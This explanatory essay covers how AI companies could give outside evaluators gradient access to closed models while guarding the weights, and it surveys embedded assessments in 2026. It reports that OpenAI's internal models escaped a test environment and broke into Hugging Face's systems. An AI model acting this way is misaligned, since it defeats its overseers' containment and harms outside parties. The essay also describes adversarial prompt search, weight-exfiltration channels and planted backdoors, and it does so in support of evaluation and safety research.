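A company can let researchers use gradients without sending them any. A prompt search with GCG computes input gradients hundreds of times, but the researcher needs only the final string of tokens. The risk of losing the weights therefore depends mostly on what leaves the company's servers.

### The least access each task needs

| Task | Least gradient access | What else it takes |
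|---|---|---|
| Find the training documents behind an answer | Influence scores | A gradient index for the same checkpoint, and permission to read the top documents |
| Group or compare training examples with one's own methods | Projected gradients | The examples' text and curvature statistics |
| Search for prompts that make the model fail | Input gradients, which can be approximate | Exact losses on chosen answers for many thousands of prompts |
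| Attack the embeddings | Accurate input gradients | A way to run the model on embeddings instead of text |
| Confine what fine-tuning teaches to a removable adapter | Masked training | Labels, two adapters and compute for fine-tuning |
| Confine what pretraining teaches | Masked training, run by the developer | Labels for the pretraining data and a new pretraining run |
| Follow one example's effect through every training step | Full gradients | Every batch and optimizer state, and several times the compute of the training run |
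| Develop a new method that works layer by layer | Full gradients | A checkpoint, and usually the training text |

These quantities differ greatly in size. For a model with a trillion weights and a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number, one full gradient takes 2 terabytes. The input gradients for 20 tokens take about 330 kilobytes per step, or about 260 megabytes over an 800-step search. A ranked list of 100 documents takes a few kilobytes, and the finished string of tokens takes less than 100 bytes.

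Even the last two tasks don't require the company to send anyone a full gradient. The researcher's program has to compute with full gradients, but it can run on the company's machines and return a much smaller result.

### Running a researcher's program next to the model

Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI already lets outsiders run one algorithm, fine-tuning, on a closed model's weights. De facto white-box access would let them run any algorithm. The researcher writes a program, and the company runs it on the model and returns only the results.

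A malicious program could hide weights in its results, for example in the last decimal places of influence scores. If the company limits results to 1 megabyte a day, copying a trillion weights this way would take about 5,500 years. But the same limit does little to protect training documents, because 1 megabyte holds several hundred pages of text. For attribution, the company would also have to round the scores and check what the program does with any text it can read.

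A company that checks an evaluator's programs before running them sees the tests in advance. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a test can change how the model behaves on it without fixing the underlying flaw. The company could reduce this problem by having a separate team review the code and keep it from the people who train the model.

The researcher also has to trust that the company ran the program on the right model and returned the true result. In their January 2026 taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues mention two technologies that could help. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers used in it. Secure enclaves are protected parts of a computer that even its operator can't look into. Charnock and colleagues say that both tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient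 on large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Fine-tuning allows a simpler check. The researcher can add a few examples that teach the model an invented fact, then ask for the examples that most influenced an answer stating that fact. If the planted examples don't rank near the top, either the method doesn't work or the company didn't run it properly.

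### Testing the program on a mock model

A long program rarely works the first time, and each failed run takes up the company's time. Casper and colleagues describe a proposed "flexible query API", which would give researchers complete access to mock versions of the model and its data. Researchers would develop their program on the mock versions, then submit it to run on the real model and data.

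A researcher can use a small model with random weights to check that a program runs, but not that it finds anything, because the model hasn't learned anything. A trained open model makes a better mock, since the researcher can plant a backdoor or some training examples in it and check that the program finds them. The program's settings may still need changing for the real model. Damping, for instance, depends on the model's curvature, and a prompt search that succeeds on one model may get stuck on another. Researchers would therefore need several rounds on the real model, and the company would have to count the results of every round toward its limit.

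A mock with the same number of layers and the same width as the real model could reveal trade secrets, since OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish this kind of detail. The company could avoid this by making the mock a different size and requiring programs to look up the model's dimensions when they run, so that the same code works on a model of any shape.

### Restricting the losses and the number of queries

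The company could instead write the programs itself and let researchers choose the inputs. One function might take an answer and return the most influential documents. Another might take a prompt and a target answer and return a shortlist of tokens worth trying. The company wouldn't have to review any outside code, and it could limit how often each researcher called each function. But researchers could only use methods the company had already built. This limitation matters because, in the prompt-search studies, the best published method missed many failures that a recombination of known methods found.

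Choosing which functions are safe is also difficult. Casper and colleagues argue that withholding all the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent someone from reconstructing a model. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but sharing the activations that enter the weights, along with the products of the two, might let someone rebuild the model. For example, if an activation is 3 and the product is 6, the weight must be 2. Gradients can leak weights in similar ways, as the previous section explained.

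A company therefore can't approve a request just because it is for something other than weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to specific requests and someone adjudicates the dispute. The adjudicator would need to understand the mathematics of reconstructing weights, because otherwise a company could block almost any request by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

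### Services that compute gradients on open models

At least two services already compute gradients remotely, but for models with public weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US project based at Northeastern University, hosts large open models for researchers who lack the hardware to run them. Researchers write code with the NNsight library, which sends the requested operations to NDIF's servers. The servers carry out these operations while the model runs and return only the values the researcher chose to save. These can include activations and the gradients at those activations, so a researcher can get input gradients by saving the gradients at the embeddings.

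NDIF shows that many people can share one large model and still run their own analyses of its internals. But anyone can download the weights of the models it hosts, so NDIF doesn't need to stop users from saving values that would reveal the weights. It therefore doesn't show that this kind of access is safe for a closed model.

Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, returns less. Users train an adapter on an open model by calling separate functions. One runs the forward and backward passes and returns the loss and the log-probability of each token. The gradients stay on the server, where another function uses them to update the adapter. Users can download the finished adapter.

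Tinker also supports custom losses, and the way it does so would be useful for a closed model:

1. The server runs the model and sends the user the log-probabilities of the target tokens.
2. The user's own computer calculates the custom loss and the rate at which it changes with each log-probability.
3. The user sends these rates back, and the server continues the backward pass from there.

Suppose two target tokens have log-probabilities of −1.4 and −0.7, and the user defines the loss as their product, 0.98. The loss changes with each log-probability at a rate equal to the other one, so the user sends back −0.7 and −1.4. The server never has to run the user's loss function. The loss also can't depend directly on the weights, which rules out the query in the previous section that returned all the weights at once.

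This design still lets the user choose the starting rates of the backward pass, so it would protect a closed model only if the gradients stayed on the server. The adapter would have to stay there too, because a user could learn about the gradients by comparing copies of it from before and after a training step. OpenAI and Google already keep customers' tuned models on their own servers, so they could offer custom losses this way without revealing much more than they do now.

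### Secure rooms and contracts

An evaluator who works in the company's offices can compute full gradients at full precision without sending anything outside. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They expect on-site work to be more flexible and efficient than an API, with less risk of someone copying or reconstructing the model.

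The main weakness of on-site evaluation is that evaluators can remember what they see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) acknowledges that on-site evaluators may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than remote ones because they are likely to come across more sensitive information, sometimes by accident. Companies could vet the evaluators, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take off-site, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. These measures suit professional evaluators better than graduate students who hope to work in the industry.

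On-site work also scales poorly, since an office can host only a few evaluators for a few months, while hundreds of academics could use a remote interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Evaluators carried out the first such assessment the following year.

Contracts support all of these designs. Casper and colleagues take financial auditing as a model. Auditors sign confidentiality clauses, agree in advance on what they may examine, and in the United States must follow legal rules on independence. A contract for gradient access could forbid researchers to combine results from several projects or to use those results to train another model.

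But a contract can't undo a leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the leak as an example of accidental exposure. Because Meta had handed over the weights themselves, the case is a warning against relying on trust alone, but it is weak evidence about interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers.

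### Where the access frameworks place gradients

Researchers who have tried to standardize outside access disagree about how sensitive gradients are. Tlaie and Farrell rate two kinds of gradient analysis as "grey to light-grey-box", which is short of full white-box access. The first looks for backdoors by checking whether particular phrases produce unusual gradients. The second identifies which parts of an input affected a decision, for example whether a model relied on someone's race or gender. Charnock and colleagues count full access to gradients as white-box.

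Both classifications are defensible because "gradients" can mean very different things. Tlaie and Farrell's second example needs only one score for each part of the input, while full access could mean terabytes of parameter gradients. An agreement would be clearer if it specified the operation, the precision and the number of queries instead of an access level.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish information about the model from access to it. Their highest level of information includes "controlled querying of datasets", where an evaluator can search the training data without receiving a copy. An evaluator who also had influence scores could trace an answer to its sources.

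Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and rated how much each kind of access would contribute to different security risks. Three of their ratings bear on gradient work:

- **Reading a model's internals** poses a high risk of model theft.
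- **Changing a model's internals**, which includes fine-tuning, poses a high risk of manipulation, such as planting a backdoor.
- **Seeing training data** poses a high risk of helping a competitor build a similar model, because it can reveal the developer's methods.

The ratings are too broad to settle how to handle gradients. The framework includes gradients in its definition of white-box access, but its entry for reading internals lists only activations, weights and architecture, and gives them a single rating for theft. Sharing an influence score would therefore seem to carry the same theft risk as sharing a complete copy of the weights. The rating for changing internals also assumes that the changes affect other users, but a researcher who trains a private copy with masked gradients can't harm anyone else's copy, provided the company deletes that private copy afterward. Hurel and colleagues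 describe their ratings as indicative and expect them to change with context.

The RUSI report's suggested controls are more useful, and include environments from which nobody can export files, interfaces limited to one evaluation task, reviews of query patterns, and credentials that expire automatically. Reviewing query patterns is especially relevant to gradients, because someone reconstructing a layer would have to send many unusual queries. The report assigns most of the technical controls to developers alone, so a company that wants to offer gradients has to pay for much of the security itself.

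The European Union's Code of Practice is the only one of these frameworks that companies have formally signed. It mentions gradients only "as appropriate" but is more specific about time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is very short for gradient work, since a single GCG run took Hofer and colleagues most of a day even on a small model.

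### What outside evaluators have in late 2026

Evaluators gained much more access during 2026, but mostly to information about how companies train, monitor and use their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access to the participating companies' most capable internal models. It also received the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering) and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

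In March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning one where outsiders work with access similar to an employee's. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they couldn't query the model involved.

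The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to host embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Whether such access includes gradients depends on which employees' access it matches. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend matching that of staff who do similar risk assessments or that of senior alignment researchers, who would normally be able to compute gradients. Testing monitors, as the March assessment did, doesn't require gradients.

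OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcement at length, says assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Examples include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. The table shows what the organizations and OpenAI have described.

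| Assessor | Subject | Access described | Gradients named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, tools and compute | No |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals | No |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | No |
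| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts | No |

Apollo comes closest to having the access attribution requires. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards. Influence scores could help answer this by showing which training episodes made a subversive answer more likely. Apollo already has checkpoints, relevant training data and compute, so the main requirement missing from the description is permission to run a backward pass.

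Goodfire is the most likely of the four to use gradients, because it specializes in interpretability and some of the field's standard tools depend on them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. METR's access is mainly to sampling and records, which are enough to find misbehavior but not to trace it to particular training examples.

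The published terms may at least show whether OpenAI is willing to provide gradients. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can request more access during their six weeks, and that Transluce will publish what they requested and what OpenAI declined. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work.

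### Trade secrets and the critics' replies

Companies worry that evaluators will leak the weights, the architecture or the training methods, deliberately or through poor security. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who evaluates several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Their later paper notes that companies may also fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or illegal. Gradient access adds to the concern about leaks but has little to do with the fear of what evaluators might uncover. It also takes staff time to build the interface, review requests and answer questions.

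Casper and colleagues reply that companies already accept similar risks from their own staff. Employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centers. The comparison with staff works well for a few vetted evaluators in a secure room, but is weaker for a remote interface with hundreds of users, where the company can't supervise anyone in person and one stolen password could let in an attacker.

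Critics of OpenAI's new program say it restricts even trusted evaluators too much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

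None of these complaints is about gradients. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded access because testing only the final checkpoint misses problems that arise earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face incident. Earlier checkpoints are also useful for attribution, because some of the more accurate methods follow training over time.

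Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse gradients to embedded evaluators. An evaluator who can already read source code and training data would learn little more about OpenAI's methods from a list of influence scores, and full gradients would never have to leave the building. The concern is more serious for university researchers, who would work remotely and in larger numbers. A company could start by offering them influence scores on fine-tuning data and prompt searches that run on its own servers, since neither requires returning a gradient.
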